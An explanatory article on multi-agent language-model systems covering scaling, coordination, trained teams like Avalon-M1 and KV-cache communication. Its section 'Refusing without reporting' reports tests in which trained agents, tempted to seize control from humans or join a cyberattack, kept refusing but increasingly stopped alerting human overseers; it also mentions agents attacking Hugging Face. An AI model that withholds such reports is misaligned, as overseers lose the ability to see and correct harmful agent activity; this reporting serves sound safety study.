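Anthropic tested groups of one to 100 agents for Claude Opus 5.5's system card, the technical report that accompanies the model. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest improvement came between one and 10 agents, and further gains were much smaller. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. This suggests that 128 agents might also match 1,024 on pandoc if they had more than six hours.

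In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found a task on which extra time does not seem to be enough. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out each game's controls, rules and goal by playing it. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so the researchers chose the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaves room for a team to improve on a solo agent.

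The agents in a team shared a folder where they recorded their findings, failures and scores. To claim an approach, an agent created a numbered subfolder and described its plan there. The file system lets only one agent create each subfolder, so two agents could not claim the same number. In Agensh, by contrast, agents have to notice an overlap themselves. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only if that approach had clearly done better, and to keep some variation of its own.

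Park and colleagues compared each team with the same number of agents working independently, counting a game as solved if any of them completed all its levels.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved, independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved, team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

In a game called LP85, none of 64 solo attempts succeeded, while teams of five won 13 times out of 20. Even if a solo agent's true chance of winning were 4.6 per cent, about the highest rate compatible with 64 failures, five independent agents would produce at least one win only 21 per cent of the time.

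Extra computation does not explain the difference either. A team of five wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but the 33 independent agents needed to match the team would have written 4.9 times as many as it did. Park and colleagues also gave one agent as many actions as a whole team, five times the usual number. On LP85, it still did far worse than the team. When they divided one agent's actions among five team members, the team did worse than the solo agent, presumably because no member had enough actions to discover anything worth sharing.

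Most of the gain comes from very few games, since teams of five solved only four of the 25. On seven games, the teams made less progress on average than independent agents, but the difference was always less than one level.

In a second task, the agents helped one another write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle, and a service scored each version. One agent proposed placing each tile where it would touch as many filled cells as possible, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score. Another agent read the proposal in the log and rebuilt the method without looking at the code. Its version ran faster and tried each tile in more positions. A third agent added a bonus for tiles that touched the walls.

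This team, the best of 20 teams of three, raised its score from about 0.80 to 0.945. The best of 60 solo runs scored 0.883. The 20 teams and the 60 solo runs used the same total number of agent-hours. The proposal took up very little bandwidth, and the second agent could test the idea by running its own version. Where agents cannot test ideas, sharing them may be less useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives no reliable score for partial progress, teams of two did no better than two independent agents.

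Teams do not always do better than independent agents on equal budgets. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could use part of their token budget to study skills that others had developed. Groups whose models chose when and from whom to learn did no better than independent agents that used the same number of tokens. But each agent in these groups was trying to improve itself, so the agents had less reason to divide the search than a team with a common goal would.

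Park and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic on agents that search for security flaws. Agents that coordinated found more flaws than independent agents, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the two used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. We should treat the proof as OpenAI's claim until other mathematicians confirm it. According to Understanding AI, the company's agents now create their own structure for each task, whereas a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference showed a strict hierarchy. This doesn't explain how the agents divided up the proof.

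Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on cooperation between agents, gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on. He said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because runs with thousands of agents are so expensive. His 10 per cent is therefore an opinion rather than a measurement, though he had little obvious reason to play down his own field.

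If Brown is right, the main benefit of so many agents was speed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much speed a group gains, using a formula from economics:

speed-up = N^λ

Here N is the number of agents and λ measures how well they can work in parallel. Doubling the number of agents halves the time needed if λ is 1 and makes no difference if λ is 0. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working on the same problem duplicate or obstruct some of one another's work. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and says this is close to economists' estimates for groups of people.

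A group's total labour is the number of agents multiplied by the time they take. Compared with one agent, it grows by a factor of N / N^λ. For 1,024 agents, this gives:

| λ | Times faster | Times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 128 | 8 |

With λ at 0.6, a job that takes one agent 64 hours takes 1,024 agents one hour. They do 1,024 agent-hours of work instead of 64, which is 16 times the labour.

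The same value can illustrate Brown's remark about 1,000 agents, though Ord made his estimate for a different model. Ten times as many agents would finish about four times faster. If 10,000 agents took three days, 1,000 would take about 12 days and use 40 per cent of the labour. A single agent would need about two years. A proof may also involve steps that depend on one another, like the k-hop questions discussed earlier, and extra agents do little to speed those up.

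The pandoc results are too coarse to test Ord's estimate. A group of 128 reached 30 per cent about three times sooner than a group of eight, while λ = 0.6 predicts 5.3 times. But Zhan and colleagues report this result only at half-hour intervals, and fewer than half of the 128 agents had started by the first check. The formula also assumes a single agent would eventually reach the same result, which may not be true of a game like LP85.

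### Two hundred agents with and without messages

A group could coordinate without messages if its members could see what the others had done. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts shared documents and code repositories as the equivalent for language-model agents, because one agent can build on another's work without exchanging messages.

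Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT tested this in SwarmWorld, a simulated landscape of 72 × 54 squares with materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, 200 agents had to gather these materials and build devices to help the environment withstand drought, pollution and storms. The agents also wrote the programs that controlled the devices, and none had an assigned role.

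The researchers compared four conditions:

- *Full culture.* The agents shared a world and could talk, post notes, teach, trade and edit the programs on one another's devices.
- *No communication.* Messages, notes, teaching and trade were unavailable. The agents could still examine devices that others had left behind and copy their programs.
- *No explicit culture.* The agents also could not copy programs or inherit skills, and the system deleted all information about who had made a device and which version it was. They could notice only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material.
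- *Independent search.* A hundred agents each worked in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in its own device to compare the two. The second agent had learned from the first device where such a machine could stand, how the program worked and which value to vary.

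According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), most reuse began when an agent looked at an existing device rather than when it received a message. The agents also took on different roles, such as exploration, building and maintenance, and switched between them over time.

In the final test, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed the devices to a series of disasters, and scored how well the devices kept working. Soha gives scores for two of the four conditions: 0.0446 for the shared world without explicit culture and 0.0356 for independent search. The shared world scored about 25 per cent higher even though its agents could neither talk nor copy programs.

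The comparison may favour the shared world. The score covers all the devices in a world, and unless each lone agent could make as many decisions as the whole group, far more work went into the shared world. Envisioning reports that independent search remained competitive when the goal was the single best device. The two scores also do not measure how much messages would have added. Envisioning notes only that explicit culture increased collaboration, and that its practical benefit varied with the measure and the length of time.

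Traces like these can replace messages about finished work. An agent that finds a working device already knows that it exists and where it is, and if the agent can read the program, it can also learn how to build another. But it cannot learn from the device what the builder plans to do next, or which designs failed and left nothing behind. Similarly, the repository in Agensh contains the finished code, while the CLAIM and FAIL entries record planned work and failed attempts.

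Agents can also deliberately leave traces of their plans. Zhan and colleagues mention an earlier project at Anthropic in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents used lock files to mark the tasks they had taken, so any agent looking for work could see which tasks were free.

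## Agents trained to communicate

Messages did little to help the agents in CooperBench and ProgramBench, and in both cases the researchers suspected that the models lacked training in teamwork. Developers can provide that training by having agents practise in teams and rewarding the results.

### Prisoners and a switch

Researchers trained agents to communicate on small problems long before language models could hold a conversation. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster and colleagues (2016) used a well-known riddle. A warden keeps prisoners in isolated cells. Each day he takes one, chosen at random, to a room with a single switch. That prisoner sees whether the switch is on and can turn it on, turn it off, do nothing, or announce that everyone has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false.

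The switch is a channel that carries one bit per day, and the prisoners need a code to give "on" a meaning. People often solve the riddle by appointing one prisoner as the counter. If the switch is off at the start, each of the others turns it on once, the first time he finds it off, and the counter turns it off whenever he finds it on. With three prisoners, when the counter has found the switch on twice, he knows that everyone has visited.

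The agents had to invent a code by playing the game repeatedly. Each day, a prisoner sees either his cell, the switch on or the switch off, and has up to four choices. By the researchers' formula, three prisoners have 4 to the power of 3,276 possible combined strategies over six days, too many to try them all.

In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), an agent chooses a message as it would any other action and learns from the reward. Suppose agent A turns the switch on, agent B misreads this and makes a false announcement, and everyone loses. A learns that the game was lost, but not whether the cause was its message, B's reading of it or bad luck.

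*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) gives A feedback on the message itself:

1. During training, A's neural network sends a number, such as 0.6, instead of a plain "on" or "off".
2. B's network uses this number as one of its inputs when it estimates how good each choice would be.
3. The training program compares B's estimates with what happened and calculates how to change B's network to reduce the error.
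4. The same calculation shows whether B's error would have been smaller if the message had been 0.5 or 0.7. The program passes this back through the channel and adjusts A's network accordingly.
5. After training, the program turns each number into "on" or "off", so the channel carries only one bit again.

With three prisoners and one network shared by all the agents, DIAL reached the best possible result much faster than RIAL. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL, so both the shared network and the feedback mattered. Shared networks were also key in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), an earlier attempt at the same riddle. Later systems such as TarMAC also learned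 which teammates to address.

DIAL works because its agents send each other numbers during training, and a number can be adjusted slightly. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so training can't move a message partway from "east" to "west". The two systems described next therefore learn from rewards, as RIAL does.

### Whose message helped?

Suppose five agents write a program that passes most of its tests. One agent saved the project by warning the others about a contradictory default value, and another posted 20 useless updates. If the team gets a single reward, both agents are rewarded equally. Working out how much credit each agent deserves is the *credit assignment* problem.

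Developers can estimate how the team would have done without each agent, much as BANDMAS does for each piece of text, but this is slow when a single attempt takes hours. They can also train only one agent, which avoids having to divide credit, or give every agent the same credit and rely on a large number of attempts to separate useful messages from useless ones.

A model's earlier training can also make cooperation harder. Noam Brown of OpenAI called cooperation between agents "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. He said reasoning models had learned to work through problems on their own, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and a common objective. Brown attributes the improvement in cooperation mainly to more general and powerful models, and did not say what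 else the company had changed.

### A trained lead with frozen workers

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a system in which it trained only the lead agent. The lead can create up to 100 workers, according to Kimi's announcement of the model. These workers run on earlier versions of the model that stay fixed during training. The lead reads a worker's report and acts on it, as it would with a web page. If a worker makes a mistake, training can only teach the lead to assign or check the work differently.

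The lead's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(perf)

Here r(perf) measures how well the team did the task. The term r(parallel) rewards the lead for creating workers, because without it the lead tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage the lead to create workers with nothing useful to do, so r(finish) rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only r(perf) remains.

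The developers also limited what they call *critical steps*. At each stage, they count the lead's steps plus those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ (lead's steps + largest number of steps by any worker)

Suppose the lead takes one step to create three workers, which take 10, 12 and 20 steps. The stage takes 21 critical steps, although the agents take 43 steps in total. Adding a worker for a small extra task leaves the count at 21, but splitting the longest job into two of 10 steps reduces it to 13. The lead therefore has an incentive to divide the work evenly. Many of the training tasks were too large for one agent to finish within its step limit, but none of the prompts told the lead to use workers.

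| Test | Solo K2.5 | Lead with workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the solo agent, with the largest speedup at the highest score. On BrowseComp, the team's lead shrank to 3.5 points when the solo agent could discard its old context, which brought the solo score to 74.9 per cent. This agrees with Anchan and Sen's model, in which much of a team's advantage comes from less cluttered contexts.

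*Kimi K2.5* does not compare the trained lead with an untrained lead that has the same workers, so we do not know how much the training contributed. The full details of the algorithm are not public, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), so outside researchers would find this hard to check. The workers report only to the lead, so this training teaches a model to divide tasks but not to hold a conversation with a teammate.

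### Nine agents and one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which a lead agent, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists. The company General Reasoning trained every member of the team. They all run on the same model, Avalon-M1-Mini, and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. The researchers started from an NVIDIA base model and first trained it on about 38,000 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. They then had it practise in 147 environments, with tasks that included rebuilding software, scientific research and betting on sport.

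The agents share a workspace and can exchange information in several ways:

- *Channels.* The CEO creates a channel for each topic, and every agent chooses how closely to follow it. With a full subscription, each post arrives word for word at the agent's next turn. With a light one, only a snippet and a pointer arrive. A muted channel delivers nothing, but the agent can still search it, and a post that mentions the agent by name still gets through.
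- *Direct messages and reports.* Agents can write privately to one another, and specialists can send the CEO structured reports.
- *An archive.* This holds longer documents, such as plans and research notes, which agents can attach to messages.
- *Traces.* An agent's trace is the full record of everything it has read and written, including its reasoning. Any agent can open a teammate's trace.

The subscriptions let agents use less of one another's context windows. If all eight teammates follow a channel fully, a 500-token post uses 4,000 tokens of context in total. If two follow it fully, two get a 20-token snippet and four mute it, the post uses 1,040. The sender gets a receipt showing how many teammates received the post in each form, so it can decide whether to contact someone directly.

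Traces let agents read the complete records Yan wanted them to share, but only when they choose to look. Each agent's context window holds about 131,000 tokens, so no agent could keep up with eight long records in full.

Training works as follows:

1. The program gives the same task to 16 teams, each with the same limit on hiring.
2. A team works until it finishes or runs out of time, and the program adds up the rewards that all its members earned.
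3. For most tasks, the program compares each team with the other 15 by calculating its *advantage*, A = (R − m) / s. R is the team's reward, m is the average of the 16 rewards and s is their standard deviation.
4. It applies this one number to every token that any member of the team wrote, making those tokens more likely in future if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the 16 teams pass 50 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and one team passes 60. Its advantage is 1, and its useless updates get the same encouragement as a warning that prevented a failure. But useless updates should appear about as often in bad teams as in good ones, so over many attempts the encouragement and discouragement cancel out. Useful warnings should appear more often in good teams, so they are encouraged overall. This takes a lot of data, and by the end of training each step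 used up to 900 groups of 16, or 14,400 attempts.

A shared reward alone doesn't encourage a team to work quickly, because a slow solo agent that passes 60 tests earns as much as a fast team that does. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and mostly chose tasks that give partial rewards along the way. A team can then earn more before the deadline by working in parallel, and messages that help it do so increase its reward. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than allowed, which partly explains why Avalon hires specialists readily.

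### Better scores or the same scores sooner

On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of olympiad-style proofs, a team with up to eight specialists scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for the same model working alone. The table also shows two ways of using more computation without teamwork. In *extended thinking*, a solo agent had to keep working until it wrote as many tokens as the team of eight. In the last column, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

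| Test | Solo | Up to two specialists | Up to eight specialists | Extended thinking | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
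| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

Extended thinking did almost as well as the team of eight on the proofs, and a smaller team did better than either. Across the 11 tests where the team of eight beat the plain solo agent, extended thinking achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Separate attempts came within a point of the team on average. They did best on tasks such as web research, where one lucky attempt is enough and easy to recognise. The team did best when it could divide the work, as on JobBench.

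Teams of eight scored lower than the solo agent on two of the three coding tests and about the same on the third, ProgramBench. On the software-fixing test, which has only 51 tasks, the team of eight solved two fewer than the solo agent and the smaller team solved four more. These differences are too small to tell us much.

The clearest advantage is speed. Zarov and colleagues measured it as *derived latency*, which excludes delays caused by a busy computer cluster. Each agent has a clock that advances by one second for every 50 tokens the agent writes, plus the time its tools take and a small amount for reading. When an agent receives a message, its clock moves forward to the time the sender wrote it, if that is later. The latest time on any agent's clock at the end is the time for the whole task.

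By this measure, the team of eight needed about a third as long as extended thinking and just over half as long as the separate attempts, for similar average scores. On an olympiad proof, the team took 48 minutes and extended thinking took 132. But extended thinking was not allowed to stop early, so it may have reached its final answer much earlier. Compared with a solo agent that could stop at any time, the team took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long on 11 of 12 tests, and wrote four to eight times as many tokens. The team therefore uses extra computation quickly, but a solo agent that can stop early usually finishes sooner.

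Teams also need time to get started. When researchers limited the research phase of a report-writing task to three minutes, the solo agent did better. With five, ten or 20 minutes, the team did better. On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended engineering and research problems, teams with up to two or four specialists overtook the solo agent after about 24 minutes. After 12 hours, they were only about one point ahead, and the team of eight was slightly behind.

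Training probably helped Avalon use its teammates. With up to eight specialists, it gained an average of 3.6 points across 16 tests compared with working alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points with the same tools, and another model, Inkling Small, lost 5.2. These losses fit Brown's account of models that had learned to think alone. But only Avalon had practised with this message board, so the other two models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork.

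Zarov and colleagues also did not train a second copy of the model on the same tasks using only solo practice. They report that average scores rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during training, but that average includes solo runs, and some of the rise must come from the model getting better at the tasks themselves.

### From equal specialists to one builder

Early in training, a typical CEO hired specialists who all reported to it directly. Later, it more often appointed a lead engineer as well. In the environments where teams build software, lead roles rose from about 1 per cent of hires to 11 per cent.

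These leads did twice as much of the building as other specialists and spent only 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. Teammates opened the lead's trace 15 times as often as one another's, but sent the lead only 3.3 times as many messages. They learned about the central part of the project mostly by looking at the lead's work, as the agents in SwarmWorld learned by looking at one another's devices.

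The teams' opening plans also changed. The share that split a program into components, with a different agent building each one, fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Avalon thus moved towards the arrangement that Yan and Anthropic recommend, in which one agent makes most of the changes. Nobody had instructed it to, although its base model's training data may have included such advice.

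The share of runs with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In one run, an agent reported a score of about 0.168 for its design of an optical component. A reviewer recalculated all 30 test cases from the data files, found that the design failed every optical requirement, and put the true score at 0.0015. The designer then found the bug in its program. Reviewers could also be wrong. One wrongly told a colleague that a ring of four carbon atoms had three, and the colleague had to count out the atoms to correct it.

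The longer deadlines may explain part of this increase, since a team with five hours has more time for reviews than a team with two. However, similar changes appeared on three coding benchmarks that were not part of the training, where the share of plans that split the work by component fell from 62 to 17 per cent. Teams still did not beat the solo agent by much on any of them, so better organisation did not necessarily produce better code. Zarov and colleagues did not test how much each of these habits contributed to the scores.

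### What coordination costs

Suppose every working relationship takes up a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents deal with one another, each has n − 1 relationships, and the share of time spent on coordination is

u = c × (n − 1)

If everyone instead reports through a hierarchy, the team has only n − 1 relationships in total. Each takes up the time of two agents, so the average share is

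u = 2c × (n − 1) / n

This cannot exceed 2c, however large the team. Zarov and colleagues fitted both formulas to the time Avalon's teams spent on long tasks, with c at about 0.048 for the first formula and 0.162 for the second.

| Agents, including the CEO | Measured share | Hierarchy | Everyone deals with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

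The hierarchy formula fits much better, but the teams did not behave like a strict hierarchy. By the end of training, specialists in the larger teams spent about 12 per cent of their time dealing with one another and at most 3 per cent with the CEO. The result also depends on whether reading and writing in the archive counts as coordination. If it does not, the hierarchy formula fits less well and the other formula fits better.

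A second formula relates coordination to speed. Compared with a solo agent, a team takes

τ = (1 − p) + p / (n × φ × ρ) + d

where p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, φ is the share of their time left for the task, ρ is the share of their parallel work that turns out to be useful, and d is any extra delay. Suppose five agents can divide 80 per cent of a task. With no losses, they would need 36 per cent of the solo agent's time. If they spend a quarter of their time on coordination, waste a fifth of their work and add a delay of 0.05, they need 0.2 + 0.8/3 + 0.05, or about 52 per cent.

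Messages lower φ but can raise ρ, for example by preventing duplicated work, so an intermediate amount should work best. In training, teams limited to two to four specialists did best when they spent 5 to 15 per cent of their time on coordination, and larger teams did best at 15 to 20 per cent. Both did worse than average above 40 per cent. The effects were small, and teams may coordinate more when a task is going badly, so sending fewer messages would not necessarily have helped them.

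### Refusing without reporting

A shared reward might make agents more cooperative in general, or only towards their own team. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60. But the share of agents choosing to cooperate fell from 98 to 56 per cent in a *stag hunt*, a game in which eight agents each choose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The agents increasingly doubted that enough others would join in, though their reasoning did not become more selfish.

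Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behave when something is wrong and a human should know about it. They ran three scenarios 30 times each on ten saved versions of the model, from training step 50 to step 200. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, loosely based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report.

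| Scenario | Agents that did the harmful thing | Reported to humans at step 50 | Reported to humans at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Falsified safety report | At most 1% | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

Refusal stayed nearly universal, while reporting collapsed in two of the three scenarios. In the third, reporting fell to about 37 per cent and then recovered, leaving no statistically significant difference between the first and last versions.

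The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the human evaluators in 97 to 100 per cent of runs up to step 180, although by then the agents almost never alerted them. At step 200, the share of runs in which an agent considered it had fallen to 70 per cent. The agents could contact the evaluators throughout, so neither bandwidth nor a missing tool explains why they so rarely did.

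Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team. They have not tested this, but plan to try rewarding such reports. The cause may also have little to do with teams, since any long training on tasks could teach a model to ignore whatever does not raise its score. Comparing the agents with a copy of the model given the same amount of solo training would help separate these explanations.

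## Sending internal states instead of words

Training changed how Avalon's agents worked together, but they still had to put everything they shared into words. *Latent communication* avoids this by sending one model's internal states directly to another.

### What a word leaves out

When a model picks one token, the message leaves out the other likely options. For example, an agent may send "Ann" without passing on that "Ben" was also possible but less likely. Spelling out the alternatives takes more tokens and still leaves out most of what the model computed. The receiving model then has to convert the words into its own internal states, which may differ from the sender's.

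*Beyond tokens* adds that models learn to write fluent text, which uses extra tokens that carry no information about the task. Two agents may also understand the same words differently, as when the maze agents read "(1, 2)" in opposite orders. Internal states can avoid such misunderstandings, but like the features that vehicles share, they are useful only to a receiver that can interpret them.

### The key-value cache

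Most of the systems in this section send some or all of the *key-value cache*, the stored numbers that a language model reads as it writes. Each of the model's layers computes two lists of numbers for every token: a *key*, which works like a label for finding the token, and a *value*, which holds the content to retrieve.

To continue the text, the model computes a third list, the *query*, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then mixes the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. If the text is "Ann chairs the board. Ben runs the bank. The head of the board is", the query should match keys from the first sentence best, so the values from that sentence get the most weight and lead the model to "Ann". Without a cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text for every new token.

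Caches are large. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, gives the dimensions for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. It has 36 layers, and each layer has eight *key-value heads*, separate sets of keys and values with 128 numbers in each list. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 152,000 carries at most log₂ 152,000, or about 17 bits. The cache entry for that token can hold 1,179,648 bits, nearly 70,000 times as many. The cache for a 1,000-token text is 147 megabytes and would take about four seconds to send over a 300-megabit-per-second wireless link, while the text is only a few kilobytes.

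The cache carries much less information than its size suggests. The model computes it from the text by a fixed calculation, so anyone with the 1,000 tokens and a copy of the model can reproduce all 147 megabytes. By the data processing inequality, the cache cannot contain more information than the tokens, at most about two kilobytes. It can contain more than a short summary of the text, because the summary leaves things out. It also saves the receiver the work of processing the text again.

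In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the cache a receiver needs. They had Qwen3-4B pass its cache to a copy of itself, divided the cache into 288 groups (one for each head in each layer), kept some of them and set the rest to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a receiver that could also read the problem got 88.3 per cent right with ten groups and 91.7 per cent with all 288. A receiver that couldn't read the problem still did badly with 150 groups.

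A model that can read the problem may solve it without any message, so the first result doesn't show that the ten groups conveyed much. The second shows that when the receiver has no other source, the information it can use is spread widely through the cache. The choice of groups also matters, and a badly chosen part of a cache can be worse than a smaller part. With 50 groups, the receiver that could read the problem scored 87.6 per cent when the researchers picked the groups most important to accuracy, but 60.5 per cent when they picked at random.

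### Passing the whole cache between copies

Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, a system in which all the agents are copies of one model. They differ only in their instructions. *SkillMem* (2026) gives planner, critic, refiner and final-answer agent as examples of their roles. The system needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
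2. It then reasons without writing. At each step, it takes the list of numbers from its last layer, which it would normally use to pick a token, and feeds an adjusted version back in as its next input. Each step adds an entry to the cache.
3. It passes the whole cache, from every layer, to the critic.
4. The critic continues from this cache, adding its own instructions and silent reasoning steps, and passes the result to the refiner, which does the same.
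5. The last agent writes the answer in words.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how the cache grows at every handoff in a team of four agents. If each of the first three agents adds 500 input tokens and 40 reasoning steps, the last one receives 1,620 entries, or about 239 megabytes for a model the size of Qwen3-8B.

Zou and colleagues prove that an agent receiving this cache produces the same output as one that receives its predecessors' outputs directly. The handoff therefore loses nothing, but the theorem doesn't show that the reasoning the earlier agents did without words was sound.

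*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that LatentMAS was about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text and raised average accuracy on reasoning and programming tests by 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Since all the agents see the same question, the theorem by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi implies that any real gain must come from extra or better computation.

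Distracting material may also do less harm when a model receives a cache instead of text. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 100 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had solved and gave its reasoning to a second copy of the model to continue. When they mixed in ten sentences from unrelated problems, the second copy got 47 per cent right from text and 93 per cent right from a cache. The gap is surprisingly large because Jin and colleagues assume that a cache and the text it came from have nearly the same effect on a copy of the same model. Something other than lost information, such as where the text appeared in the prompt, may explain part of it.

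### Sending only what the receiver asks for

Whole caches also fill the receiver's context with everything the other agents read, which defeats the purpose of splitting the reading among them. In the CacheBack study, three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and reported to a fourth. Together, their caches would come to almost 18 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B and leave no room in the receiver's context window for an answer.

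CacheBack therefore has the receiver send its question first, as in the lookup task where the agent with the error code spoke first. Each sender measures how strongly the words of the question match each position in its cache and sends only the best matches. Averaging these scores over all the words can hide relevant positions. Suppose one position gets a weight of 0.9 from one of ten question words and nothing from the rest, while another gets 0.1 from all ten. The averages are 0.09 and 0.10, so the vaguely related position ranks higher. CacheBack corrects for this by giving extra weight to positions that match particular words strongly.

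With Qwen3-8B and a quarter of the positions, the team gave complete answers to 55.3 per cent of questions, compared with 40.7 per cent when the agents wrote reports. The median time for a batch of 50 questions fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The agents that wrote reports also had the receiver's question, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had to guess what mattered.

The gain may come more from choosing passages than from sending internal states. Rossi and colleagues point out that the sender can transmit most of the selected positions as the ID numbers of the original tokens, which the receiver then processes itself. The exception is the sender's silent reasoning, which has no such IDs. A CacheBack message is therefore mostly excerpts from the source, and an agent that quoted the same excerpts in text might do nearly as well.

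### Translating between different models

Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly. Different models may have different numbers of layers and heads, and even caches of the same size can represent the same text differently. *Cache-to-Cache*, by Fu and colleagues, trains a translator called a *fuser* for each pair of models. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, describe how it works:

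1. The sender and receiver both read the same text, and each fills its own cache.
2. For each token and layer, the fuser joins the two models' keys into one list and compresses it to the receiver's internal width.
3. A small neural network mixes them and calculates an update for the receiver's keys, with a weight for each head.
4. A learned switch decides for each layer whether to apply the update. If it does, the fuser adds the update to the receiver's own keys.
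5. A separate network does the same for the values, and the receiver answers from the updated cache.

Training changes only the fuser and leaves both language models unchanged. For the two small models in the table below, the fuser has 478 million parameters (trained numbers), compared with only about 600 million in the receiver, and takes up 956 megabytes.

Latent Cache Flow shrinks this translator to 39 megabytes. It processes keys and values together, since both come from the same internal state, and compresses each token's 2,304 numbers per layer to 128 before calculating the updates. Rossi and colleagues then removed the layers that contributed little or did harm, which left nine of the 28 layers and reduced the translator to 13 megabytes.

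The sender in this test was Qwen2.5-0.5B and the receiver Qwen3-0.6B. The scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Method | MMLU-Redux | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU-Pro | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 34.9 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 | – |
| Sender alone | 38.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 | 15.1 | – |
| Text message | 41.0 | 49.5 | 44.0 | – | – |
| Cache-to-Cache | 42.5 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 19.6 | 956 MB |
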